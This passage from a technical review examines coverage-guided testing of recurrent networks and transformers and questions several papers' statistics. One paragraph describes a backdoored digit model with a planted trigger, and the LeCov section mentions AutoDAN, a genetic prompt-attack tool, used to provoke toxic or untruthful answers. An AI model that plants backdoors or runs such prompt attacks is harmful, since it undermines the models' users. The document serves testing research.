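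The best evidence for targeting comes from IMDB, where the method found more failures with smaller changes. It changed about 10% of the words on average, compared with 14% for random mutation. But both averages exceed the stated limit of 5%, and those for MNIST and UCF101 are also far above their limits of 0.01 and 0.1. Huang and colleagues do not explain this. They may have measured the limits and the averages on different scales.

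The suites had equal numbers of tests, but targeted mutation may have tried far more than 10,000 mutants to build its suite. In the published algorithm, a targeted search runs many mutants through the model and adds only the best one to the suite. Random mutation with the same number of model runs might have found as many failing seeds.

The number of failing seeds also depends on how many tests a model receives. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models by testing each one until it reached a set level of temporal coverage. IMDB model 1 took 5,841 tests, of which 3.9% failed, and had 138 failing seeds. IMDB model 2 took 1,575 tests, of which 4.7% failed, and had 68 failing seeds. Model 1 looks more robust by failure rate but less robust by failing seeds, though it received almost four times as many tests.

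### What raises coverage

Coverage rises with the number of tests even when the tests get no better at finding failures. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, give the log of a testRNN run with random mutation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing:

| Tests so far | Failures | Failure rate | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
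| 1,000 | 149 | 15% | 10% | 14% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 366 | 18% | 33% | 24% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 1,606 | 16% | 71% | 43% | 98% |

As the number of tests rose from 2,000 to 10,000, boundary coverage more than doubled while the failure rate dropped slightly. The later tests reached new behaviour but were no more likely to fail. All 1,606 failures came from 51 seeds, an average of about 31 each.

Coverage also rises with the variety of the seeds. Huang and colleagues generated 5,000 tests from 100 seeds, or 2,000 from 10 seeds for the molecule model, and varied the number of categories from which the seeds came:

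| Model | Seed categories | Neuron coverage | Boundary | Step-wise | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 93% | 10% | 43% | 38% |
| MNIST | 10 | 100% | 95% | 86% | 79% |
| IMDB | 1 | 100% | 23% | 45% | 24% |
| IMDB | 2 | 100% | 81% | 54% | 64% |
| Lipophilicity | 1 | 81% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Lipophilicity | 10 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| UCF101 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| UCF101 | 10 | 100% | 58% | 58% | 67% |

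They treat each label as a separate function of the network and conclude that testRNN's coverage approximates how many functions a suite tests. Neuron coverage cannot do this, since inputs from one label are enough to bring it close to 100%. But a tester can count labels to make sure that every one is represented. Coverage would be more useful if it rose with variety within a label, for example when sarcastic reviews were added to a suite of negative ones, but the experiment does not test whether it does.

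Huang and colleagues compared testRNN's criteria with neuron-level ones by building minimal suites, from which removing any input would lower coverage. On MNIST, a minimal suite with 100% neuron coverage reached only 10% boundary, 0% step-wise and 10% temporal coverage. A minimal suite for KMNC reached 10%, 29% and 44%. On IMDB, the KMNC suite reached no more than 7% on any of the three. The criteria evidently measure different things, but the size of the suites may exaggerate the difference. A suite of ten inputs can produce at most ten of the 243 temporal patterns, and the paper does not give the suites' sizes.

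In another experiment, Huang and colleagues first added normal mutants, which had label-preserving noise but were not adversarial, until coverage almost stopped rising. They then added adversarial examples, and coverage rose again. This was especially clear for temporal coverage on IMDB. The experiment gives better evidence than a comparison with the seeds alone, because adding more normal mutants would have raised coverage very little. But Huang and colleagues do not report whether the adversarial examples had larger changes than the normal mutants, which could also explain the rise.

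Huang and colleagues also tested a model with a backdoor, a fault that an attacker creates by training the model to give a chosen answer whenever a small trigger appears in the input. They trained one normal digit model and one with a backdoor, then measured the coverage of the training images from one class at a time. In the backdoored model, adding clean test images did not change coverage, but adding images with the trigger raised step-wise coverage from 18% to 25% for the digit 0 and from 18% to 21% for 6 and 9. Temporal coverage rose by two or three percentage points, and boundary coverage did not rise. In the normal model, images with the trigger added no more coverage than clean ones.

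This experiment has good controls, but the effect is small. The step-wise figures fit a count over all 28 rows of the image, so the trigger added just one or two rows. The images with the trigger were also ready-made. A tester who does not know the trigger would have to generate such an image, and random noise is very unlikely to produce one. Huang and colleagues say only that the criteria are sensitive to backdoor inputs, and that accurate detection would need more refined criteria.

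### Comparison with DeepStellar

For a direct comparison, Huang and colleagues had both tools generate 100,000 tests from 100 MNIST images.

| Method | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|
| DeepStellar, state-guided | 1,588 |
| DeepStellar, transition-guided | 1,661 |
| testRNN, random | 1,778 |
| testRNN, targeted | 1,830 |

They conclude that testRNN is better at finding bugs. However, testRNN's random mutation, which doesn't use coverage, already finds 117 more failures than the better of the two DeepStellar methods. The best testRNN result is 169 failures ahead of that method, so coverage guidance can explain at most the other 52, a gain of 3%. Targeted mutation achieved that gain while raising boundary coverage from 57%, step-wise coverage from 67% and temporal coverage from 70%, all to 100%.

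Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences between the tools, such as how they alter images. The distance limit may also contribute. Huang and colleagues used one limit per model in all their experiments, and if they applied it to DeepStellar too, it would have excluded DeepStellar's more distant failures. They do not report distinct failing seeds for this comparison.

Huang and colleagues also claim that testRNN's suites do well on DeepStellar's criteria but that DeepStellar's do not do well on testRNN's. On DeepStellar's basic state coverage, testRNN's targeted suite reached 78%, close to DeepStellar's own 80% and 82%. DeepStellar's state-guided suite reached only 5% boundary, 10% step-wise and 12% temporal coverage, although the 100 seeds alone had reached 14%, 38% and 24%. Adding tests to the seeds cannot lower coverage, so the figures must be low because Huang and colleagues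 reduced the suites to minimal ones before this comparison. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much DeepStellar's full suites covered.

The comparison also includes a diversity score, which measures how much the failures from one seed differ in the direction they change it. For a seed x₀ with failing mutants x₁ to xₙ, the score is −(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ − x₀, xⱼ − x₀), where cos is the cosine of the angle between two changes. The score is −1 if all the changes point the same way and rises towards 0 as they spread out. The paper gives the upper limit as 1, but the double sum cannot be negative, so the score cannot exceed 0. The third method in the table is an attack that follows the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change affects the output most.

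| | testRNN | DeepStellar | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity, seed 1 | −0.277 | −0.468 | −0.598 |
| Diversity, seed 2 | −0.289 | −0.438 | −0.556 |
| Average change, seed 1 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Average change, seed 2 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

testRNN has the most diverse failures and the smallest changes, but only two seeds support this result. The table also does not separate random from targeted mutation, so it cannot show that coverage is responsible.

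Random noise alone would score about as well. Suppose an image is entirely black and the noise averages zero. A pixel cannot be darker than black, so testRNN cuts off the negative half of the noise, and every change brightens the image. The average cosine between two such changes is 1/π, which gives a score of about −0.32 when there are many mutants. MNIST images are mostly black, and testRNN's actual scores are −0.28 and −0.29.

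Distance is also a doubtful measure of how natural an image is. A slight rotation changes many pixels, so the distance is large even if the result looks like ordinary handwriting. Faint random noise produces only a small distance, although ordinary handwriting doesn't contain such noise.

### The case for diversity over correlation

Doubts about coverage were widespread by the time the final version of the testRNN paper appeared. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, link a slight fall in publications in 2021 to scepticism about the criteria. In the testRNN paper, Huang and colleagues accept that coverage need not correlate strongly with adversarial examples, as Li and colleagues and Dong and colleagues found, but argue that coverage should not be judged by that correlation.

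They point out that adversarial examples are only one type of defect. A gradient attack can find any number of them, but they tend to cluster in one small region of the input space. If users rarely or never send inputs from that region, fixing those defects does little for reliability. When developers don't know how people will use a model, it is safer to spread the tests over many kinds of internal behaviour. The tests should also be natural, meaning close to real data, because a tester could easily get diversity alone by choosing strange inputs that lie far apart. On this view, a good method finds the most diverse and natural defects within a fixed budget.

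This goal is reasonable and reflects the difference between faults and failures, but the claim that coverage helps achieve it also needs evidence. If coverage does help in this way, targeted mutation should produce more diverse and more natural failures than random mutation.

The figures for failing seeds support the first half of that prediction, most clearly on MNIST and UCF101. But the changes were larger on those two models, so the failures were less natural by the paper's own measure. Targeted mutation improved both measures only on IMDB, where the gain in failing seeds was small. Huang and colleagues could have calculated the diversity score separately for random and targeted mutation, but they do not report that comparison.

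The number of distinct failing seeds can also differ from the number of distinct faults, since all 97 failing reviews might share a single fault, and two mutants of one review can fail for different reasons. Counting seeds keeps hundreds of near-copies from inflating the total, but finding the faults would require some analysis of why the inputs fail.

In *testRNN*, an earlier short paper on the first version of the tool, the same group (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) deliberately did not aim tests at the coverage criteria, to avoid "gaming against criteria". The concern is that coverage may stop being a useful sign of thorough testing once testers try to maximise it. The comparison with DeepStellar fits this concern, since targeted mutation brought all three criteria to 100% but found only 3% more failures than random mutation.

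Golshanrad and Faghih take the opposite position and report a statistical relationship between their coverage criteria and a recurrent network's error rate. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers follow the same distribution, and found that accuracy in the covered areas differed significantly from overall accuracy. This suggests that a network makes more errors in some regions of its state space than in others, but it does not show that a suite with higher coverage will find more failures than another of the same size.

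### RNN-Test and models that output sequences

Three of testRNN's four models output a label, which makes it easy to recognise a failure. Guo and colleagues built RNN-Test mainly for recurrent networks that output a sequence, such as a sentence. They define two criteria, neither of which needs training data:

- Hidden state coverage = entries that were the largest in their state vector / all entries in the state vectors. The idea is that the largest entry has the most influence on the next prediction.
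- Cell state coverage = entries of the memory vectors cₜ for which tanh(cₜ) falls in a given section / all entries in the memory vectors. Guo and colleagues divide the range from −1 to 1 into five sections and calculate a figure for each.

Hidden state coverage is always low for small suites because, barring ties, one input covers exactly one entry in each vector. If the vectors have 200 entries, one input covers 0.5% of them.

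RNN-Test also uses coverage differently from DeepStellar and testRNN, which mutate inputs at random and then choose which mutants to keep. It calculates the gradient of a two-part objective and changes the input to increase that objective. The adversarial part is hₜ₋₁ + cₜ − hₜ, summed over layers. A higher previous state and memory normally lead to a higher current state, so pushing the current state the other way should make the network behave abnormally. The coverage part is the sum of several uncovered entries that are already close to being covered.

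For speech, RNN-Test adds the resulting change to the recording. Text needs an extra step because a slightly altered word vector usually matches no real word. RNN-Test keeps moving the vector along the gradient until the nearest real word, or character for the spelling model, differs from the original, and then makes that single replacement.

Guo and colleagues ran their main experiments on three models, all small or old by the standards of 2026. The first is a two-layer LSTM language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and they tested it on 25 sentences. The second corrects spelling, and they tested it on 160 sentences with mistakes. They tested the third, DeepSpeech 0.1.1, on 20 recordings. It is the larger of the two speech models in the DeepStellar experiments.

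Because sequence outputs have no single label that can flip from right to wrong, Guo and colleagues count a changed input as adversarial if it makes the model perform worse. For the spelling and speech models, they measure performance by word error rate and BLEU, a score for how closely an output matches the correct one. The success rate is the share of changed inputs that reduce performance. This is a much weaker standard than requiring a wrong label, since one more wrong word can be enough.

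RNN-Test evaluates the language model by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. In one example, it replaces the last word of "no it was n't black monday" with a dollar sign, and perplexity rises from 260 to 514. But the new sentence makes no sense, so a good language model should give it a higher perplexity, and the rise does not indicate a failure.

| Method | Language model, perplexity | Spelling, success rate | DeepSpeech, success rate |
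|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 150.46 | – | – |
| Random change | 229.97 | 64.58% | 40.67% |
| Neuron coverage only | 150.46 | 73.61% | 10.00% |
| Hidden state coverage only | 238.07 | 75.00% | 40.00% |
| Cell state coverage only | 236.96 | 77.78% | 55.00% |
| FGSM only | 240.07 | 73.61% | 90.00% |
| FGSM + hidden state coverage | 256.91 | 73.61% | 90.00% |
| FGSM + cell state coverage | 256.91 | 70.83% | 90.00% |
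| RNN-Test with hidden state coverage | 285.13 | 73.61% | 100.00% |
| RNN-Test with cell state coverage | 277.44 | 76.39% | 100.00% |

Guo and colleagues report in their abstract that state coverage guidance achieved success or generation rates 4.17% to 97.22% higher than neuron coverage. The top figure is the language model's generation rate, the share of inputs for which a method produced any changed version. Neuron coverage scored 0% because they counted only 20 neurons in this model, one per layer and time step, and four or fewer inputs were enough to cover them all. Random replacement scored 100% on the same measure.

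Random change is a more informative baseline. Cell state coverage alone beat it by 13 percentage points on spelling and 14 on speech. Hidden state coverage beat it by 10 points on spelling but did no better on speech. These are the paper's most favourable results for coverage guidance, but part of the advantage may come from using the gradient, which random change does not do. On spelling, every method that follows a gradient has a success rate between 71% and 78%, whatever quantity it tries to increase. A fairer control would follow the gradient of randomly chosen state entries, whether or not the suite had already covered them.

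The FGSM rows isolate the effect of adding coverage to an existing attack. Perplexity rose by 7% on the language model, but the success rate did not improve on either of the other two models. The table has no such comparison for RNN-Test's own attack because Guo and colleagues do not report its performance without coverage.

They also compared RNN-Test with the early testRNN results on MNIST. RNN-Test produced adversarial examples from 348 of 500 images with hidden state coverage and from 279 with cell state coverage, while testRNN had found 26 or 63 in 2,000 tests. The comparison is weak evidence about the coverage criteria, because the two tools ran on different LSTMs and RNN-Test follows a gradient, whereas testRNN applies random noise.

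Guo and colleagues use a set of plots as evidence of diversity. They took one input per model, recorded the changes that different methods made to it and displayed them with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The changes from coverage guidance did not resemble those from the adversarial search. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence against Li and colleagues' view that neuron coverage guidance produces much the same changes as an ordinary attack. However, one input per model is very little evidence, and t-SNE does not reliably preserve the distances between separate groups of points. Random changes would also differ from those of an attack. The plots suggest that coverage guidance searches in different directions from an attack, but they are not evidence that it finds different faults.

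Guo and colleagues distinguish between using coverage as a guide and as a score. Across the three sequence models, they found weak or negative correlations between coverage and how much the tests harmed performance, but they do not publish the figures. For suites of the same size, coverage differed by less than 5% between methods, while success rates on DeepSpeech ranged from 10% to 100%.

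## Attention coverage used to trim and order language tests

DeepStellar, testRNN and RNN-Test use coverage to generate new tests. Coverage could also help with existing tests, by filtering out redundant ones or ranking the likely failures first. Researchers designed two coverage criteria for transformers with these uses in mind, MNCOVER in 2022 and LeCov in 2024, and tried them on BERT, its variant RoBERTa, LLaMA2 and Vicuna. All four models are small or old by 2026 standards.

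### CheckList's test sentences

MNCOVER filters tests from CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced for finding errors in language models without looking inside them. The tester lists the capabilities a model needs, such as handling negation, names or typos, and writes up to three types of test for each one:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. "I didn't love the food" should come out negative.
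- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing one city with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the prediction more positive.

Templates can generate many such sentences with little effort. A template for negation might have slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, as in "I didn't love the food". With five negations, six verbs and ten things, it produces 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 sentences. CheckList then reports the share that the model gets wrong.

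These failure rates can be high even for models that are accurate on ordinary test data. BERT was 92.7% accurate on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, but failed on 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". RoBERTa was 94.8% accurate and failed on 7.2% of them. Swapping two letters changed BERT's prediction in only 5.2% of cases and RoBERTa's in 3.8%.

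Many of the 300 sentences will look alike, so some may be unnecessary. Ribeiro and colleagues use a large number because a model may handle some forms of negation and not others. A good filter would keep the sentences that reveal such differences and drop the rest.

### Bins for words and word pairs

Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, proposed filtering test sentences by comparing which attention neurons they activate. In their illustration, "I liked the cabin crew" comes first, and the filter drops "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft" because they activate the same neurons. It keeps "The customer service was exceptional".

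Their criterion adapts KMNC, which divides each neuron's training range into equal sections. They call the sections bins and apply them to two kinds of value:

- Word-level neurons are the entries of the vector that each layer produces for each position in the text.
- Attention-level neurons are the attention weights, one for every pair of positions in every attention head. A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer.

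For BERT with texts of up to 128 tokens, the attention level has 128 × 128 × 12 × 12 weights, or about 2.4 million. Sekhon and colleagues give the size of the word level as 128 × 768 × 13, or about 0.1 million, but that product is about 1.3 million. With ten bins per neuron, the criterion has over 36 million units across both levels.

Plain coverage, which they call COVER, combines the two levels:

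COVER = (word bins reached + λ × attention bins reached) / (all word bins + λ × all attention bins)

The number λ sets the weight of the attention level. If λ is 1 and a test suite reaches 30 of a model's 100 word bins and 50 of its 400 attention bins, coverage is (30 + 50) / (100 + 400) = 16%.

Every bin belongs to a position, so the same word counts separately as the third and as the fifth word of a sentence. Adding "Honestly," to the start of a sentence shifts every later word and could raise coverage, although the tester learns almost nothing new from it.

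### Masks for important words and pairs

Most words matter little to the prediction, and Sekhon and colleagues wanted to ignore the bins that such words reach. They therefore learn two masks. One has an on/off switch for each word in the vocabulary, and the other has a switch for each pair of words. They learn the switches as follows:

1. They insert an extra layer between BERT's word vectors and the rest of the network. It blanks out words whose switch is off and mixes information between pairs of words whose switch is on.
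2. They freeze BERT's own parameters, so that training changes only the new layer.
3. They train this layer to reproduce BERT's original predictions, with a penalty on the number of word pairs that are switched on.

The models with masks made the same predictions as the original ones in 97.4% to 99.8% of cases. Masked coverage, or MNCOVER, counts a bin as reached only if an important word or pair reached it. In the small example, if important words reached 12 of the 30 covered word bins and important pairs reached 20 of the 50 covered attention bins, MNCOVER is (12 + 20) / 500 = 6.4%. The denominator is still 500 because the masks remove words rather than positions, and an important word could reach any bin.

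The masks are trained to preserve the model's own predictions, whether or not these are correct, so the filter may miss some faults. If a model wrongly ignores "not" in some kinds of sentence, a mask could switch "not" off and still reproduce the model's predictions. The filter would then give less weight to the word that causes the failures.

### Failure rates before and after filtering

Sekhon and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on sentiment (SST-2) and on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. For sentiment, they started with 1,500 CheckList tests per transformation, their term for one kind of template or change. They went through the tests in order and discarded any that did not raise coverage. The QQP models were trained on a different paraphrase dataset, so some of their failures may come from the change of data.

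The paper reports that its test suites are 64% smaller on average and 13% better at detecting failures over 24 transformations, although its sentiment tables list 23. The 64% and 13% figures both come from BERT on sentiment analysis, the most favourable of the published results, and the 13% is a gain in percentage points.

The tables give two figures for each failure rate after filtering. Sekhon and colleagues ran the filter with ten thresholds for how much a test must raise coverage to stay in the suite. The main figure in each cell is the highest failure rate at any threshold, and the subscript is the average over all ten. The 13-point gain is calculated from the highest rates.

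| Model and tests | Gain at best threshold, COVER | Gain at best threshold, MNCOVER | Average gain, COVER | Average gain, MNCOVER | Tests removed, MNCOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 13.51 | 13.78 | 1.10 | 1.55 | 63.57% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 6.68 | 7.29 | −1.10 | −1.85 | 62.95% |
| BERT, question pairs | 5.96 | 6.15 | −0.96 | −0.33 | 88.86% |

Averaged over the thresholds, filtering raised BERT's failure rate on sentiment by 1.55 points and lowered the other two failure rates. The masks have little effect. They add at most 0.6 points to the gain at the best threshold, and on RoBERTa the average result is better without them.

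Individual transformations vary a great deal. These are some of the MNCOVER results for BERT on sentiment:

| Transformation | Failure rate, all tests | Best of ten thresholds | Average of ten | Tests removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change names | 5.14% | 100.00% | 16.86% | 62.84% |
| "Used to", "but now" | 29.87% | 53.30% | 46.75% | 84.61% |
| One typo | 6.60% | 10.00% | 6.24% | 10.00% |
| Punctuation | 5.40% | 6.80% | 6.26% | 9.11% |
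| Random web links and user names | 15.40% | 17.86% | 11.56% | 87.60% |
| Question answered "no" | 85.20% | 86.22% | 77.16% | 83.12% |

For changed names, the average failure rate can only be 16.86% if exactly one threshold gave 100% and the other nine averaged 7.6%. That threshold must have left at most about 5% of the tests, and perhaps only a handful, because only 5.14% of the original tests failed.

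The filter removes few typo tests, and the average failure rate barely changes. A random typo probably splits a word into unusual pieces, so nearly every misspelt sentence reaches new bins and the filter keeps it. The filter therefore helps least with typos, which produce many variations of one simple problem.

On BERT, the average failure rate rose for 13 of the 23 transformations and fell for ten. Three transformations account for the whole average increase: changed names, added negative phrases and sentences with "used to". Across the other 20, the rate fell by an average of 0.3 points. On RoBERTa, the average failure rate rose for seven transformations and fell for 16, including those three.

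### What a higher failure rate proves

The best threshold would look good even if the filter chose tests at random, because failure rates vary widely among small subsets. If 5% of a large suite fails, there is a 95% chance that at least one of ten random subsets of 20 tests has a failure rate of 10% or more. A tester also couldn't know which threshold was best without already knowing which tests fail.

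The two headline figures also come from different suites. Removing 10% of the tests with typos could raise the failure rate from 6.6% to at most 7.3%, so the reported failure rate of 10% must come from a threshold that removed at least a third of them. The figures for tests removed therefore seem to be averages over the thresholds. If so, the 64% reduction depends largely on which thresholds Sekhon and colleagues chose.

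In a separate experiment on RoBERTa, the filter removed 29% of the tests when any rise in coverage was enough to keep a test. It removed 54% when a test had to raise coverage by 0.0001, 71% at 0.001, 89% at 0.01 and 97% at 0.1. Only the first 29% were strictly redundant, meaning that they added no coverage. These figures appear under the paper's graph, while the main text gives the shares kept in place of the shares removed.

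Sekhon and colleagues describe the filter in their abstract as retaining failing tests, but they do not count how many it kept. Of the 1,500 tests in the form "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No", about 1,278 failed. Removing 83% leaves about 253 tests, so the filter must have removed more than 1,000 failing ones. On the question pairs, changing the same location in both questions caused failures in 5% of tests, or about ten out of 200. After filtering, the failure rate was 0% at every threshold, so a developer using the shorter suite would conclude that the model had no problem with locations.

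Removing a thousand failures of the same form may do no harm, unless they include the only examples of some other fault. A developer can't determine whether they do from the failure rate or the size of the suite. CheckList's grouping by capability already provides much of the information about which failures belong together. After filtering, the failure rate can also no longer be used to estimate how often the model gets that kind of sentence wrong.

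It is also unclear how much work the filter saves. The tester has to run a test through the model to measure its coverage, and CheckList tests come with expected results, so the tester already knows whether a test failed by the time the filter discards it. A shorter suite would save time when people read the results or rerun the tests on later versions of the model, but a later version may have different internals, which would make different tests redundant.

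### Missing baselines for the filter

Sekhon and colleagues did not compare the filter with a random selection of equal size. On average, a random selection has the same failure rate as the full suite, so the filter's average changes in failure rate (1.55, −1.85 and −0.33 points) are a rough substitute for that comparison. These changes suggest that coverage was hardly better than chance at picking out failures.

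The paper compares MNCOVER directly with random selection only for data augmentation, where altered sentences are added to the training data. BERT reached 90.41% accuracy on SST-2 after adding 6,541 sentences chosen with MNCOVER, and 90.45% after adding the same number chosen at random. With 14,005 question pairs, accuracy was 91.03% with MNCOVER and 90.96% with random selection. Both methods improved on the original model by about 0.1 to 0.2 points, and neither was clearly better.

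Sekhon and colleagues omit the same control when they use MNCOVER to judge test sets that people wrote in three rounds, each meant to be harder for the model than the last. Coverage of RoBERTa-Large was 17.5% with the first round's tests, 18.2% with the first two and 18.5% with all three. They take the rise as a sign of novelty, but more tests from the first round might have raised coverage just as much.

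A text-similarity filter would be another natural baseline, and it needs no access to the model. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, tested a similar idea on 46 prompt templates with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their method repeatedly runs the test that is furthest from those it has already run. To measure distance, they use normalized compression distance:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

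Here C is the length of a text after compression, and xy is the two texts joined together. If y mostly repeats x, the compressed xy is hardly longer than one of the texts compressed alone, so the distance is close to 0.

This ordering significantly improved the score for finding failures early, by 7.24% on average over random order, but the results depended heavily on the task. On a scale where random order scores about 50, the method scored 82.6 on following directions but 35.6 on some logic puzzles. Ordering by distances between sentence embeddings, which are vectors meant to capture a sentence's meaning, gave no significant gain overall. Yoon and colleagues used different models and tasks from Sekhon and colleagues, so the two methods still need a direct comparison. But a coverage filter has to perform well enough to justify its extra computation over a method that needs only a compression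 program.

Paraphrases are a more basic problem for a coverage filter. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to reword ordinary questions and ran both versions through Llama-2-7b-chat. The internal states for the original and reworded questions clustered together throughout the network, but the reworded questions still raised attention-layer coverage by about 3% to 33%, depending on the criterion. A filter based on those criteria would keep many of the paraphrases.

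Zhou and colleagues also left out criteria that, like MNCOVER, need each neuron's training range, because measuring these ranges would take too many resources. Storing the internal states for 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes, and they estimate that those queries amounted to only 0.0002% of the training data. Measuring ranges is practical for a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, but not over the full training data of a large language model.

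*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires coverage criteria for safety testing to be insensitive to synonyms, and reports that neuron-level criteria do not meet this requirement. It measures coverage along a few directions in the model's internal states that relate to the concept under test. Like the masks in MNCOVER, this is meant to remove irrelevant variation, but it works on concepts instead of individual words. Finding the directions requires a set of example prompts, so the tester has to know in advance which concepts matter.

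### LeCov's nine criteria

LLaMA2 and Vicuna, unlike BERT, produce an answer token by token, so their internal values change at every step. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines nine criteria that take these steps into account.

Four concern attention. MNCOVER uses the weights between pairs of words, while LeCov uses the output of each attention head, which is a vector. At each step it reduces the vector to a single number and records which of k sections the number falls in. The four criteria differ only in that number:

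- KMAC uses the mean of the entries.
- KVAC uses their variance, or spread.
- KSAC uses their skewness, which measures how lopsided they are.
- KKAC uses their kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

Three criteria apply to neurons in the feed-forward networks. Instant hyperactive neuron coverage (IHNC) counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold at any step, which extends ordinary neuron coverage over time. Frequent hyperactive neuron coverage (FHNC) requires the output to exceed the threshold at more than r steps of one answer. Instant top-k neuron coverage (ITNC) counts a neuron as covered if it is among the k most active in its layer at any step.

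The last two, KMEC and KMLC, divide a measure of uncertainty into sections and count how many the model's output covers. KMEC uses entropy, and KMLC uses the likelihood of the output. Neither measures how uncertain the model is. If entropy is extremely high at every step, all the values may fall in one section, so KMEC will be low, whereas an answer whose entropy varies between high and low will score higher.

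Xie and colleagues first checked whether coverage reflects the variety of the tests, as Huang and colleagues had done with testRNN. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods, and generated 1,000 tests from 100 seeds belonging to one, two, three or all of its label categories. On LLaMA2-7B, ITNC rose from 18.8% with one category to 32.1% with all categories. IHNC started higher and rose from 90.8% to 99.6%.

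### Ordering prompts with LeCov

Xie and colleagues ranked the prompts from highest to lowest coverage, calculated separately for each prompt, and examined the top 5%, 10% and 15%. They compared this ranking with random order and three uncertainty scores designed for classifiers: DeepGini, MaxP (based on the top probability) and Margin (based on the gap between the top two probabilities).

They report the results as mean absolute error, where lower is better, but do not define the error. In the toxicity results, the mean absolute error always equals the mean squared error, which happens when every individual error is 0 or 1. The figure may therefore be the share of selected prompts that did not produce a toxic answer. If so, the error on the question-answering datasets may be the distance between a judge model's score and the score for a clear failure.

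The table gives the best LeCov criterion for each model on three question-answering datasets. The last two columns are approximate because the errors vary slightly with the number of prompts selected.

| Model and dataset | Best criterion | Its error | Best baseline | KMEC and KMLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, TruthfulQA | KMLC (uncertainty) | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.41–0.48 |
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | ITNC (neurons) | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
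| LLaMA2-7B, NQ-Open | KSAC (attention) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna, TruthfulQA | FHNC (neurons) | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | FHNC (neurons) | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.44–0.48 |
| Vicuna, NQ-Open | FHNC (neurons) | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

FHNC did best on all three datasets with Vicuna, but four different criteria have the best result somewhere in the table, including KKAC, an attention criterion, on toxicity. Choosing the best of LeCov's nine criteria after seeing the results gives it an advantage over the four baselines. A tester has to choose a criterion in advance, and Xie and colleagues recommend starting with the attention and neuron criteria, for example KSAC or FHNC.

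The internal criteria did better than LeCov's own uncertainty criteria in most of these cases. However, KMLC had the lowest error on LLaMA2-7B with TruthfulQA and nearly tied with FHNC on Vicuna with TriviaQA. In the other four cases, KMEC and KMLC did worse than random order. Reversing a ranking that is reliably worse than random should give a better one. In those four cases, prompts that took the model through few levels of uncertainty may have been more likely to fail.

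DeepGini, MaxP and Margin might also have been stronger baselines with a better adaptation. Each score uses one set of label probabilities, but a generated answer has a new set for every token, and Xie and colleagues do not explain how they combined these sets.

Answer length could explain part of LeCov's advantage. All nine criteria count what happens at any step of an answer, so a longer answer has more chances to reach new sections or activate more neurons. It also has more chances to include a false statement. Ranking prompts by answer length in tokens would have been a simple control.

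### Guided testing with a random control

Xie and colleagues also used LeCov to guide a search for failures. Their loop is much like DeepStellar's, but it changes prompts by replacing, deleting, inserting or swapping words or by adding punctuation, and it counts untruthful or toxic answers as failures.

The random baseline uses the same loop but decides at random whether to keep each prompt, which is close to the control that the DeepStellar experiments needed. The other two baselines are versions of AutoDAN, an attack tool that evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm.

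With LeCov guidance, an average of 76% of tests across the datasets caused failures on LLaMA2-7B, compared with 57% for the baselines. On Vicuna, the averages were 49% and 43%. IHNC had the highest failure rate for six of the eight model-dataset pairs. On LLaMA2-7B with NQ-Open, its rate was 86%, compared with 70% and 66% for the two versions of AutoDAN and 60% for random selection.

Coverage guidance beat random selection by 26 points, which is among the better results for the method on text. But Xie and colleagues do not report how often the random method kept a prompt, and the number of kept prompts affects how far the search moves from its seeds. In the test of variety, IHNC coverage was above 90% even with seeds from one category, so few later prompts can have activated a new neuron. KMAC coverage stayed below 10%, which left far more to explore, yet IHNC usually guided the search better.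 The advantage over random selection may therefore come partly from how many prompts the loop keeps.

They also do not report the failure rate on the unchanged seeds. If LLaMA2-7B already answers half of those questions wrongly, much of the 76% would occur without any search. Deleting a word can also change a question's correct answer, just as it can change the correct label of a film review.

### Attention measures since LeCov

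Later researchers have not settled on attention as the best place to measure coverage. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues list MNCOVER as the only criterion specific to transformers. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, leaves out measures based on attention heads on the grounds that they require choosing layers, heads and a way to combine them, and that these choices are not comparable across different kinds of transformer.

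Other recent work diversifies the inputs instead. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports a search method that covered 78% of the input features it tracked, the same as random sampling, but found substantially more failures. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so testers can also use it on commercial models available only through an online service.

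## Coverage on transformers: adversarial text compared with harmless noise

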